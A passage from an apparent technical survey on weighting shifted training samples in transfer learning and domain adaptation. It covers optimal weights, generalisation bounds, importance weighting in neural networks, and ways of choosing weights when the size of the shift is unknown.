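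The shifted samples thus act as a regulariser, a term in the training objective that pulls a model towards certain solutions and so makes it less sensitive to noise. As m grows, their average loss approaches a fixed function of the model's parameters, and the weight 1 − α sets the strength of this pull. Jain and colleagues illustrated this with simulated linear regression on 1,000 target samples with 500 inputs each. They made the true coefficients of the two groups perpendicular, so that the direction of one set could not be inferred from the other, but a well-chosen weight on the shifted samples still lowered the target error.

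### Why the best solution uses every shifted sample

Without weights, a developer has to limit the number of shifted samples, and in the running example even the best number lowers the squared error by just under 10%. A developer who can adjust the weight has no reason to discard any shifted samples, and the best weight lowers the error by up to 28%.

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended this result to models fitted by maximum likelihood. They give each target sample a weight of 1 and each shifted sample a weight of w. For a model with one parameter, the expected distance between the learned and the target distribution is approximately

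½ × [(n + w²m) / (n + wm)² + (wm / (n + wm))² × t]

where t measures the shift, as in the earlier work on pooling by Zhang, Fu and colleagues. Minimising this over both w and the number of samples shows that the developer should use all available shifted samples, each with the weight w = 1/(1 + tm). For the average of a bell curve, where t equals δ², this is the same ratio of 1 + mδ² as in the threshold example. The best weight has the same form in a model with many parameters.

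The proof is asymptotic. It assumes that n and m are large and comparable in size, and that the target and shifted parameters differ by at most the order of 1/√n. Bias and variance are of similar size at such distances, and the choice of weight matters most there. The proof does not cover large shifts or small samples, so it does not conflict with the examples of Loog and colleagues.

With several shifted groups, the best weights also depend on the directions of the shifts. If half of the shifted samples lie 0.16 too far right and the other half 0.16 too far left, equal weights cancel the bias, and the shifted samples' value is no longer capped at that of 39 target samples. If two very large groups are shifted in the same direction, the group with the larger shift may get a weight of zero. In that case, "using all samples" means only that the developer need not remove any before choosing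 the weights.

### The older bound and its rule for ignoring shifted data

The older theory of domain adaptation leads to different advice. Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on the target error of a classifier trained with the weighted objective. In a slightly simplified form, the error is at most

best possible target error + 4C × √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + 2(1 − α) × A

except with a small probability η. C measures how much room there is for chance to mislead the learner:

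C = √(2V × ln(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 × ln(8/η))

V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. A measures the mismatch between the groups, and it has two parts:

- **Half the divergence between the input distributions.** To find the divergence, take two classifiers and compare how often they disagree on target inputs and on shifted inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference for any pair of available classifiers.
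- **The joint error λ.** This is the lowest sum of target error and shifted error that any single classifier can achieve.

A developer can choose α to minimise the bound. De Silva and colleagues state the solution using ρ, roughly the ratio C/A. If n is at least 4ρ², the best weight is α = 1, which means ignoring the shifted samples completely. Otherwise it is

α = n/(n + m) × (1 + m / √(4ρ²(n + m) − nm))

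In an example based on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues put the threshold at about 3,130 target reviews. Above that, the rule is to ignore reviews of other products, even an infinite number of them. They also describe a case in which there are too few shifted samples to be worth using. Their formula does not quite support this, because when the number of shifted samples m is small and the number of target samples n is below the threshold, it gives the target samples a weight close to 1 but not equal to 1.

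In the exact calculation for the threshold example, α = 1 is never the best choice, although it can be in the bound. In the bound, giving the shifted group a small weight u adds a mismatch penalty of 2uA and reduces the sampling term by about 4Cu/√n. Both are proportional to u, so if the penalty is larger than the reduction, it is larger no matter how small u is. In the exact calculation, the penalty is proportional to u², so a small enough weight always reduces the error.

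The linear penalty comes from a worst-case argument. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any classifier, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)A. Using this limit twice gives the factor of 2. The limit has to hold for every classifier and every pair of distributions with the same mismatch, but in the running example the learner ends up near the best target threshold, where a small displacement barely changes the error.

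The joint error λ makes the rule stricter still. It measures how hard the task is as well as how much the groups differ, so it stays above zero whenever no classifier can be perfect. In the running example, even the best threshold misclassifies 30.85% of target cases, so λ would be 0.617 with no shift. With m = 1,000, V = 2 and η = 0.05, the rule discards the shifted samples once there are about 370 target samples, although the exact calculation still gives the shifted group 9% of the weight, which lowers the squared error by 9%. If the two distributions were identical, the rule would still discard the second group from about 440 target samples onward, even though its samples would be just as good as the target ones.

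The large constants also explain why De Silva and colleagues could learn nothing from the bound about the error in the running example. With 100 target samples and no shifted ones, the sampling term alone is 2.24, so the bound guarantees only that the error will not exceed 255%. The true error is 30.94%. The developer would need about 1,400 target samples to bring the guarantee below 100%.

Even a tighter bound would not settle how error changes as samples are added. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) cautions that expected error need not fall at every step just because a bound on it shrinks with sample size. Jain and colleagues add that such bounds do not show the full benefit of weighting.

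The bound can still be a rough guide to the weight. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that their review dataset was far too small for the bound to give meaningful error rates, so they compared the shapes of the curves. The weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error, and the best weight moved towards 1 as the number of target reviews grew. This does not confirm the rule for ignoring shifted data, because the exact formula n/(n + k) also approaches 1 as n grows. With many target samples, the two recommendations differ by only a small weight on the shifted group, so the difference in error would be hard to detect in an experiment.

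## Does weighting work for neural networks?

In the threshold example, weighting is guaranteed to help because the learner only combines two averages. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In the two main studies, a well-chosen weight lowered target error, although the search procedure in one of them predetermined some of its findings. However, research on class weights has shown that when a network is trained long enough to fit every sample, the class weights can end up having no effect.

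### Weighted training on pictures

De Silva and colleagues repeated their experiments with the PACS animal photos and the pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks, this time telling the learner which samples were shifted. At each number of shifted samples, they compared pooled training, a target weight of α = 1/2 and the best α found by a search. As before, they averaged ten runs and tested only on target pictures.

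The weight found by search lowered the error on all three highlighted CIFAR-10 pairs. In tests across all 20 pairs, with both SmallConv and WRN-10-2, the networks could reportedly use the shifted samples to do better on the target task.

With equal weighting (α = 1/2), adding shifted samples reduced the error on PACS but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs. The CIFAR-10 result differs from the threshold example, where error falls at any fixed weight. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the PACS styles may be similar enough for even a crude weight to work.

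With data augmentation, α = 1/2 was enough to make the error fall steadily, and the searched weight lowered it further. Augmentation had not stopped the error from rising in pooled training, so it helped only in combination with weighting. One possible reason is that a network cannot easily memorise images that change each time it trains on them, which matters for the dispute described below.

### How the search shaped the findings

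De Silva and colleagues report that the best α rises with the number of shifted samples and comes very close to 1 but never reaches it. They conclude that shifted samples always bring some benefit, even if they are very different from the target samples. However, their search could not have chosen an α of 1, or a lower α for a larger number of shifted samples. For each number, they tried ten evenly spaced values, starting from the best α for the previous, smaller number and stopping short of 1.

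Under this rule, α would move towards 1 even if the search picked one of the ten values at random at each step. Each step would close, on average, 45% of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0.5, α would average about 0.975 after five steps.

De Silva and colleagues chose this range because they expected the best α to rise with m, as it does in their calculation for the threshold example. But that calculation applies α to sums of losses, while the network experiments apply it to group averages. On the scale of averages, the oracle weight falls as m grows. If networks behave the same way, the best weights may lie outside the range they searched, and weighting could help more than the results show.

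The choice of data for tuning could have the opposite effect. Tuning α requires held-out target samples, but for these runs De Silva and colleagues describe only a test set and no validation set. If they chose α by its test error, they picked the lowest of ten noisy results, and the reported error would be lower than the same weight would give on new pictures. The results for α = 1/2 do not have this problem, because nobody tuned that weight.

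### Target samples in each batch

A network learns from small batches of samples, adjusting its parameters after each batch. When shifted samples greatly outnumber target samples, a random batch may contain no target samples. With 30 target pictures and 600 shifted ones, for example, a batch of 16 has less than one target picture on average, and about 46% of batches have none. Such a batch carries no information about the target loss, however heavily that loss is weighted.

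De Silva and colleagues therefore filled a fixed share of every batch with target samples, either 50% or 75%. They averaged the loss within each group before applying α, so the share affects how precisely each batch estimates the two group losses but not the weighted objective.

The effect of batch make-up was tested on one pair, with airplanes and cars as the target task and ships and trucks as the shifted samples. At α = 1/2, the make-up hardly mattered. With the weight found by search, the error was lowest when 75% of each batch came from the target group. This makes sense when the weight is close to 1, because most of the noise in training then comes from the target loss.

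The pooled runs used ordinary random batches. The gap between pooled training and the searched weight may therefore come partly from the batches.

### A scaling law for mixed training sets

Jain and colleagues tested a wider range of weights and data, and tried to predict the error at each weight. Their *scaling law* is a formula for the target error of a model trained on a mixture, based on how models do when trained on each group alone. It concerns the excess error, which is the target error minus the lowest error that any amount of target data could achieve. The formula needs four quantities:

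- E is the excess error after training on the n target samples alone.
- F is the excess error on the target task after training on the m shifted samples alone.
- F∞ is the value that F approaches as the number of shifted samples grows without limit.
- β describes how fast the error falls with more target samples. E is proportional to 1/n^β, so a small β means slow progress.

Written with the target weight α, the law is

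excess error ≈ (1 − α)² × F∞ + [α² × E^(1/β) + (1 − α)² × (F − F∞)^(1/β)]^β

The first term is the harm from the shift that more samples cannot remove. The bracket contains the error due to limited data. Raising E to the power 1/β gives a quantity proportional to 1/n, which behaves like the variance of an average. The law combines these quantities as variances are combined, then raises the result to the power β to get back an error. With β = 1, E = 1/n, F = 1/m + δ² and F∞ = δ², the law becomes the formula for the threshold example.

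Jain and colleagues estimated β and F∞ from models trained on one group at a time and then predicted the error of models trained on mixtures. They compared these predictions with the average of ten runs for each combination of n, m and α. The table gives their fitted values, with errors in percentage points.

| Target data | Shifted data | Model | β | Lowest achievable error | F∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
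| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | logistic regression | 0.27 | 10.1 | 14.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | Goodreads book reviews | logistic regression | 0.27 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | small neural network | 0.37 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-100 pictures | 9-layer residual network | 0.40 | 0.13 | 19.9 |
| Women with cancer | Men with cancer | survival regression | 1.55 | 29 | 29 |

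On the film reviews, the best weight always gave a lower error than training on either group alone, and the error at that weight fell as either group grew. Pooled training gave a higher error than the best weight, and its error sometimes rose as the number of shifted samples grew. In all the datasets, the law predicted the error on mixtures well for most combinations.

The apparent similarity of two datasets does not reliably predict F∞. Jain and colleagues describe Rotten Tomatoes as belonging to the same domain as IMDB and Goodreads as substantially different. But for logistic regression, Goodreads was the better substitute, with an F∞ of 10.1 points compared with 14.8 for Rotten Tomatoes. They had selected only Goodreads reviews with one or five stars, which may express clearer opinions.

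The fitted values also show how much the shifted reviews could help. If target-only training leaves the small network with an excess error of 5 points, the law predicts that adding unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews, at a target weight of about 0.8, would lower it to about 4.6 points. Collecting 24% more IMDB reviews would have the same effect. If β were 1, unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews would lower the excess error to 3.3 points.

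Some of the experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. CIFAR-100 has no classes in common with CIFAR-10, so Jain and colleagues relabeled its pictures using the predictions of a network they had trained on 10,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set. When there are fewer than 10,000 target samples, the labels of the "shifted" pictures therefore carry information from more target pictures than the target group contains, which would not happen with real shifted data.

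In the cancer experiment, a model predicts how soon each patient's disease will progress from the activity of 500 genes. Its error is the share of pairs of patients that it puts in the wrong order, so guessing gives 50%. Adding the two fitted values gives an error of 58% for a model trained on unlimited data from men, which is worse than guessing and hardly believable. The error also jumped when the weight on women, the target group, reached zero, so Jain and colleagues substituted runs in which women's records had 5% of the weight.

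The estimated "lowest achievable error" is also unreliable. It should depend only on the task, but for the same IMDB reviews it is 10.1% with logistic regression and 14.5% with the network. The law is therefore useful for describing errors between the two extremes, but its fitted limits may not be the true limits.

### What if a network can fit every sample?

One objection to weighting is that large networks can often classify every training sample correctly. If some setting of the parameters brings the loss on every sample to zero, it also brings the weighted objective to zero, whatever the weight. Changing the weight then has no effect on which solution is best, unless α = 1, which removes the shifted samples from the objective. A developer could still choose between target-only training and using all the samples, but if using all the samples did harm, no weight below 1 would repair it.

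De Silva and colleagues reply that α did affect the error in their experiments, perhaps because a deep network's loss comes close to zero but never reaches it. This observation counts against a simple version of the objection, but the explanation is incomplete because weights can lose their effect even when the loss stays above zero.

The best-known evidence is Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect was gone. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test pictures on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only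 in their random starting point. The effect also faded in a small replication on CIFAR-10, reported in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025).

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, explains much of this. Write z for a sample's *margin*, which measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. When z is large, the loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

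w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

Weighting a sample by w thus has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln w, which is about 5.5 for a weight of 256. Once a model classifies every sample correctly, further training keeps raising the margins, because this always lowers the loss. A difference of 5.5 matters when margins are around 10 but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) showed formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, training with any positive weights leads to the same boundary. This boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest samples of each class.

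In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the result to methods that change the weights during training, such as those that repeatedly increase the weight on the group with the highest loss. In a linear model with squared loss, each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the inputs. If there are more parameters than samples and the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one point that fits all the samples, and the weights affect only the route to it. Zhai and colleagues proved that very wide networks trained with squared loss behave in nearly the same way. Their proof assumes that training continues indefinitely, and networks of ordinary width may behave differently.

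### When the weights keep their effect

**Early stopping.** If the effect of the weights fades during training, a developer can stop before it disappears. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, traced how this works on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights, its progress on all these distinctions was balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so the weights change only the order of learning.

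Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. However, early stopping does not always make weighting effective. Zhai and colleagues point to large comparisons on realistic data in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training even with early stopping.

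L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the effect of weighting the samples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Weighting also had some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but had none after Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation.

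Weighting has little effect unless the penalty is strong enough. Zhai and colleagues proved for very wide networks with squared loss that if the training loss still falls below ε despite the penalty, the predictions of weighted and unweighted training differ by at most order √ε. In their example, a linear model trained on six images of digits, weighted and unweighted training reached the same solution under a weak penalty but different solutions under a penalty 100 times stronger, which also worsened the fit to the training data.

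Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of weighting to the exponential decay of cross-entropy. They propose a loss that decays more slowly, for example as 1/z, where z is the margin. Multiplying this loss by a weight of 256 is the same as dividing the margin by 256, so the weight matters just as much when margins are large.

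They tested the loss on pictures of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and on photos of celebrities in which the smallest of four groups had 33 training pictures. They trained all networks until they fitted every sample, with ten runs per setting. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but clearly helped with the new loss, which raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping improved the results with both losses. Discarding pictures from the larger groups and using cross-entropy was also highly competitive.

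Discarding samples changes the set that the network has to fit, so its effect does not fade. Byrd and Lipton found that cutting the number of training pictures in one class clearly changed the predictions, and that weights failed to cancel the imbalance. Repeating samples does not work the same way, because a copy adds nothing new to fit. With shifted samples, discarding means the developer is again choosing how many to include, which gave a much smaller gain than weighting in the threshold example.

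**Retraining only the last layer.** A network's last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit every sample. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that weights still work in this setting but that the usual choice is too weak. Suppose a share p of the samples belongs to the rarer class, and write q for the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. The usual weight for the rarer class is (1 − p)/p, which gives both classes the same total weight. For bell-curve data and squared loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

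(1 − p)/p + ((1 − p)/p − 1) × q / (2p − q)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the better one is 7. Once q reaches 2p, no weight can equalise the errors. In experiments on real images, the best weight also grew as the number of samples shrank. In the mathematical model, discarding samples from the larger class did worse than weighting because it leaves fewer samples per parameter. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, likewise found that the usual weights ignore the variance caused by limited data, and that optimising the weights significantly improved last-layer retraining.

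### Where the dispute stands

The two sides mostly describe different training conditions. Weights lose their effect when a network fits every sample, trains for a very long time with cross-entropy and has little regularisation. Weights can still have an effect if any of these conditions is not met.

The experiments with shifted samples used conditions that favour weighting. SmallConv has batch normalisation, and De Silva and colleagues trained all their networks with a small L2-type penalty. Jain and colleagues trained their picture network with such a penalty for only 16 passes, and tuned the penalty's strength for their review network on held-out target reviews. The positive results from both groups therefore do not contradict those of Byrd and Lipton, but they also do not show that weighting would still work after much longer training.

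Most research on the fading effect concerns weighting rare classes or subgroups, whereas shifted samples may follow a different rule from target samples. If the same input had different labels in the two groups, no network could fit both, and the weight would always matter. But exact duplicates are rare in pictures or text, so a large network may still be able to fit two conflicting groups.

The effect of a sample weight thus depends on how the network is trained. Wang and colleagues proved that, in one setting, their loss gives good results with a weight close to the cube of the usual one. A value of α taken from the ideal formula, or tuned for a short training run, may therefore be wrong for a longer run or another loss. A developer can check whether the weight has any effect by training with two very different values of α and comparing the predictions. If the predictions differ no more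 than those of two networks trained with the same α from different random starting points, tuning α further is pointless until the developer changes the training procedure.

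## How is the weight chosen when the size of the shift is unknown?

The oracle weight depends on the shift size δ, which a developer has to estimate from data. In the running example, the natural estimate is the difference between the thresholds computed from the target samples and from the shifted samples. Its variance is 1/n + 1/m, so with 100 target samples its standard error is at least 0.1, however many shifted samples there are. The true shift of 0.16 is therefore at most 1.6 standard errors from zero. At 1.6 standard errors, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the shift in about 36% of training sets, and the estimate would have the wrong sign in about one set out of 18.

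Errors of this size change the weight a lot. With unlimited shifted samples, the oracle weight is 0.72. Underestimating the shift by one standard error gives a weight of 0.26, and overestimating it by the same amount gives 0.87. Overestimating is safer. A fixed weight of 0.87 has a squared error of 0.0080, still below the 0.0100 from target samples alone, while a weight of 0.26 has an error of about 0.015.

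### The cost of held-out target samples

De Silva and colleagues recommend tuning α on held-out target samples. If those samples never return to the training set, tuning reduces the benefit of the shifted samples. In the running example, unlimited shifted samples are worth about 39 target samples, so holding out 40 gives a higher error than training on all the target samples alone, even with the oracle weight. Holding out 20 leaves the equivalent of 119 target samples, which cuts the reduction in squared error from 28% to 16%. With only 64 shifted samples, which are worth 24 target samples, holding out 25 also raises the error overall.

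These figures were calculated as if the held-out samples identified the oracle weight exactly, but 20 samples give very little information about it. On average, the thresholds from target-only training and from the oracle weight classify fewer than 2% of cases differently, so most sets of 20 would contain no such case. In the mammography study, the validation set had about 15 suspicious exams, so few that an AUC near 0.74 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, not much less than the drop of 0.093 that the Chinese scans caused.

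*Cross-validation* avoids permanently withholding target samples from training. The developer divides the target samples into, say, five parts. For each candidate α, the developer trains on four parts and all the shifted samples, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The developer then picks the α with the lowest average error and *refits* the model with it, using every target sample and all the shifted ones.

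The choice is still noisy, and it is tuned to a smaller training set than the final one. With five parts, the developer compares weights by training on 80 target samples. In the running example, the oracle weight is 0.67 for 80 target samples and 0.72 for the full set.

Validation search has a guarantee in one setting. Jain and colleagues analysed linear regression with an L2 penalty, normally distributed inputs and a number of samples proportional to the number of parameters. As both numbers grow, the error approaches a predictable curve at all weights simultaneously. A search over a grid of weights then reaches nearly the lowest error on that curve, provided the validation set is large enough to measure it. The guarantee does not account for how much the validation samples would have helped if used for training. For their film-review experiments, Jain and colleagues set aside 10,000 IMDB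 reviews for validation and another 15,000 for testing, which a developer short of target data could not do. In the earlier example, where unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews helped as much as 24% more IMDB reviews would have, permanently holding out about a fifth of the IMDB reviews would cancel the benefit.

### Predicting the weight from a scaling law

The scaling law of Jain and colleagues offers a way to choose α without training on mixtures:

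1. Train models on target samples alone, using several sample sizes, and fit a curve to their errors.
2. Do the same with shifted samples alone, still measuring the error on the target task. A relatively small number of shifted samples is enough.
3. Put the fitted values into the law and find the α that gives the lowest predicted error.

The developer can also use the law to predict how much more shifted data would help before buying it. But fitting the curves also requires target test data, and Jain and colleagues measured the law's inputs on large test sets. With few target samples, the estimate of F∞, the error that more shifted samples cannot remove, is about as uncertain as the estimate of δ. The law is also not guaranteed to hold in general, and some of its fitted limits were implausible.

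### Estimating the shift and plugging it in

A *plug-in* rule puts an estimate of the shift into the formula for the oracle weight. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, studied such rules for a problem at Google. The company had a small panel of consumers, chosen by random sampling and paid to share their viewing data, and potentially a much larger panel of volunteers who might differ from the population. When the task is to estimate a single average, the problem has the same formulas as the threshold example. Writing D for the estimated shift, the plug-in weight is

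α = (D² + 1/m) / (D² + 1/m + 1/n)

This rule tends to give the target samples too much weight, because noise makes D² larger than δ² by 1/n + 1/m on average. Chen and colleagues also derived the weights around which cross-validation settles, and these tend to favour the shifted samples. With 1,000 shifted samples and an estimated shift of exactly 0.16, the plug-in weight is 0.73, equal to the oracle weight, while cross-validation gives about 0.60 when leaving out one sample at a time and 0.55 with five parts. If the estimated shift is below about 0.106, cross-validation results in pooling, which would happen in about 30% of training sets in the running example.

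The table gives the average squared error of the plug-in rule for 100 target samples and unlimited shifted ones. Target-only training has an error of 0.0100 in every row.

| True shift δ | Pooled | Plug-in weight | Oracle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0069 | 0.0039 |
| 0.16 | 0.0256 | 0.0106 | 0.0072 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0125 | 0.0090 |
| 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0103 | 0.0099 |

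At the shift in the running example, the plug-in rule is about 6% worse than ignoring the shifted samples, even though the oracle weight would be 28% better. The rule halves the error when there is no shift and increases it by at most about 25% when there is one, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who has grounds to expect a small shift.

This trade-off is unavoidable in one dimension. Any rule that sets α from the data must do worse than target-only training for some shifts, unless the two always have the same expected error. This follows from Charles Stein's 1956 proof that the ordinary average of a single quantity is *admissible*, which means that no other estimator has an expected error that is never higher, whatever the true values are, and lower for at least some of them.

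Chen and colleagues compared several rules on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 target and 1,000 shifted samples. The plug-in rule had the lowest worst-case error, followed by leave-one-out, ten-fold and five-fold cross-validation, in that order. The worst rule tested for a difference between the groups and pooled them if it found none. With the shift in the running example, that rule would pool the groups about two-thirds of the time. Rules that relied more on the shifted samples did better when the shift was small and worse when it was large.

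### Why more dimensions help

A model with several parameters gives several measurements of how far apart the two groups are, but α is still one number. Suppose the hospital measures many substances in 100 of its own patients, has unlimited outside records, and the shift is 0.16 for every substance. For one substance, the squared estimated shift averages 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so a single estimate is nearly useless. The average over 100 independent substances has a standard deviation of only 0.0035.

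An identity of Stein's makes the effect exact. Let d be the number of quantities and Q be n times the total squared distance between the two groups' estimates. With unlimited shifted samples and a known noise level, the plug-in weight is Q/(Q + d). The change in total squared error compared with target-only training is the average, over training sets, of

(d / n) × ((4 − d) × Q − 2d²) / (Q + d)²

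With d = 1, this is positive when Q exceeds 2/3, which means an estimated shift above 0.082 for 100 target samples. With d = 4 or more, it is negative for every Q, so the plug-in rule reduces the error whatever the size of the shift. Stein's own shrinkage rule, which pulls less strongly towards the shifted group, needs only three dimensions to do the same.

Chen and colleagues proved a corresponding result for linear regression with normally distributed noise. Using only the target samples is inadmissible if the model has at least 5 coefficients and there are at least 10 more target samples than coefficients. With 5 coefficients, 15 target samples are enough. The minimum rises from 4 coefficients to 5 because the noise level also has to be estimated. The gain from adding the shifted samples is largest when there is no shift and approaches zero as the shift grows.

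They also developed *data-enriched regression*, which fits separate coefficients to each dataset but adds a penalty for differences between the two models' predictions:

squared errors on target samples + squared errors on shifted samples + λ × squared differences in predictions

With λ = 0 the two fits are independent, and as λ grows they approach pooled training. To choose λ without held-out data, Chen and colleagues used AICc, a criterion that adds a penalty for the model's flexibility to the training error. They simulated 1,000 target samples and 10,000 shifted samples with twice the noise variance. With no shift and 2 coefficients, data enrichment had 1.73 times the error of an oracle, compared with 4.13 times for target-only training. With 10 coefficients, the ratios were 1.15 and 3.18. Data enrichment did better than target-only training at every simulated shift size when the model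 had 5 or 10 coefficients, but not at every size when it had 2 or 4. The theorem covers a simpler plug-in average of the two fits, and neither result extends to neural networks.

### The best rate that any method can guarantee

The worst-case limit that Chen and Feng proved for tilted boundaries has a simple geometric meaning. The inputs fill a ball, and a flat boundary through its centre separates the region where one label is more likely from the region where the other is. An arrow of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary, gives the direction in which the first label becomes more likely. The shifted group has its own arrow, which describes how its labels change. Two quantities relate the arrows:

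- **s, the transferable strength**, is the length of the part of the shifted group's arrow that points in the target's direction. It is small if the shifted labels are noisy, and it counts as zero if this part points the opposite way.
- **τ, the tilt**, is the length of the part at right angles to the target's arrow.

The limit is the *minimax* excess error, the lowest worst-case value that any method can achieve. Up to constant factors, it is

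1 / (n + ms² / (1 + mτ²))

The ceiling on what the shifted samples are worth, s²/τ², depends only on the angle between the two boundaries. An angle of about 9° gives a ceiling of 39, the same as in the running example. Noisier shifted labels shorten both parts of the arrow in proportion, so the ceiling stays the same but approaching it takes more samples.

### Checking a fit against target samples

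The best weight in this problem depends on s and τ, which the developer does not know. Chen and Feng's *selector* comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimax error without knowing either. It divides the target samples into four blocks and the shifted samples into two, and then works as follows:

1. One block from each group provides an estimate of s. If the estimate is clearly positive, the selector proposes α = n/(n + ms), with n and m now counting the samples in the blocks used for fitting. For s = 1 this is pooling.
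2. The selector trains a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, with this weight on another block from each group.
3. It trains a fallback classifier on a third block of target samples.
4. The fourth target block gives a rough estimate of the target boundary. The selector accepts the source-assisted classifier only if it agrees with this estimate everywhere except in a narrow band around the estimated boundary. Otherwise it returns the fallback.

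The band covers the cases for which there are too few target samples to decide, so the selector may use the shifted samples there. The band's width is proportional to √(log(n + m)/n), and mistakes near the boundary add little error, so mistakes inside the band add error of order log(n + m)/n at most. Therefore, even if the shifted group is completely misleading, the selector's error is at most a logarithmic factor above the target-only rate.

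A proposal that ignores the tilt can come close to the best possible error because choosing the better of pooling and target-only training already does. In the threshold example with unlimited shifted samples, that choice never has more than twice the squared error of the oracle weight. A result that holds "up to constants" therefore cannot show whether a method tunes the weight well or only chooses well between the two extremes. In the running example, the whole benefit of the oracle weight is a factor of 1.4, while the logarithmic factor for 100 target and 1,000 shifted samples is about 8.

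Splitting the data also reduces accuracy when samples are small. If 100 target samples were split into four equal blocks, the source-assisted classifier would have only 25 of them. Even with the oracle weight and unlimited shifted samples, it would do only as well as a classifier trained on 64 target samples, fewer than the 100 available. Chen and Feng also do not provide an efficient way to run the check. It tests a grid that, in two dimensions with 1,100 samples in total, would have on the order of 10¹⁸ points.

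Chen and Feng used a simpler rule in their own experiments, which had 50 target and 1,000 shifted samples arranged around two spiral arms. They compared weights by five-fold cross-validation on the target samples, repeated five times, and used the shifted samples only if doing so lowered the average validation loss by more than 0.01. They then refitted the chosen model on all the data. When the two groups had the same distribution, the rule did much better than target-only training, but not as well as pooling when shifted samples were very numerous. When they rotated the shifted group's boundary by 135°, the rule selected target-only training in all 100 runs of one experiment. The theorem does not cover this rule, but the rule is easy to use and discards no target samples.

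### What data cannot reveal

Choosing the weights from the training data need not make learning much harder. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, studied data whose distribution changes over time. They split the error into a learning error, due to limited data, and a drift error, due to the change in distribution. Their bound on the learning error holds for all candidate weights at once, so it still holds when the weights are chosen after looking at the data. The bound depends on the effective sample size, which for two groups is 1/(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m). With 100 target and 1,000 shifted samples, the effective sample size is 1,100 for pooling and about 185 for the oracle weight of 0.73. Pooling is therefore better for the learning error alone. The only reason to choose a higher α is to reduce the drift error, which the bound does not estimate.

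For a fixed set of available classifiers, a learner can protect itself against a bad source without knowing how far away it is. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, describe a guarantee that the error is, up to constants, no more than the smaller of

- the error from learning on the shifted samples, including the part that more of them cannot remove
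- the error from learning on the target samples alone.

They proved that no method can improve on this in general. Their procedure trains one classifier on each group and keeps the one trained on the shifted group unless it does clearly worse on a held-out target sample. That sample is as large as the target training set. In theory, this again changes the result only by a constant factor, but in the running example, holding out that much data would hurt more than the procedure would help.

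The guarantee weakens if the developer also has to choose the type of model, such as the size of a network. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a problem with two nested sets of classifiers, one of which transfers well from the shifted group to the target and the other badly. The samples that would distinguish the two sets are so rare that at least 7 out of 8 training sets contain none. If target samples are scarce enough, a learner that is told which set is better can have an error that shrinks like 1/m, while for any other learner the worst-case error may shrink only like 1/√m, or more slowly. Real problems may be easier, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions would narrow the gap. But developers usually tune the model and α together, which the guarantees for choosing α alone do not cover.

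When there are many shifted groups, the developer must also decide which ones to trust. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, considered many sources with a fixed number of samples each. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee that error will fall as the total number of samples grows, even under seemingly generous assumptions about how the sources relate to the target.

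Not knowing the size of the shift adds relatively little error when the model has many parameters and there are few sources. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) analyses a case in which one of T − 1 source tasks matches the target exactly and the others are equally far from it. Not knowing which source matches adds an unavoidable error proportional to log(T), whereas learning d parameters without transfer has an error proportional to d. With 10 tasks and 500 parameters, the first error is therefore much smaller than the second.

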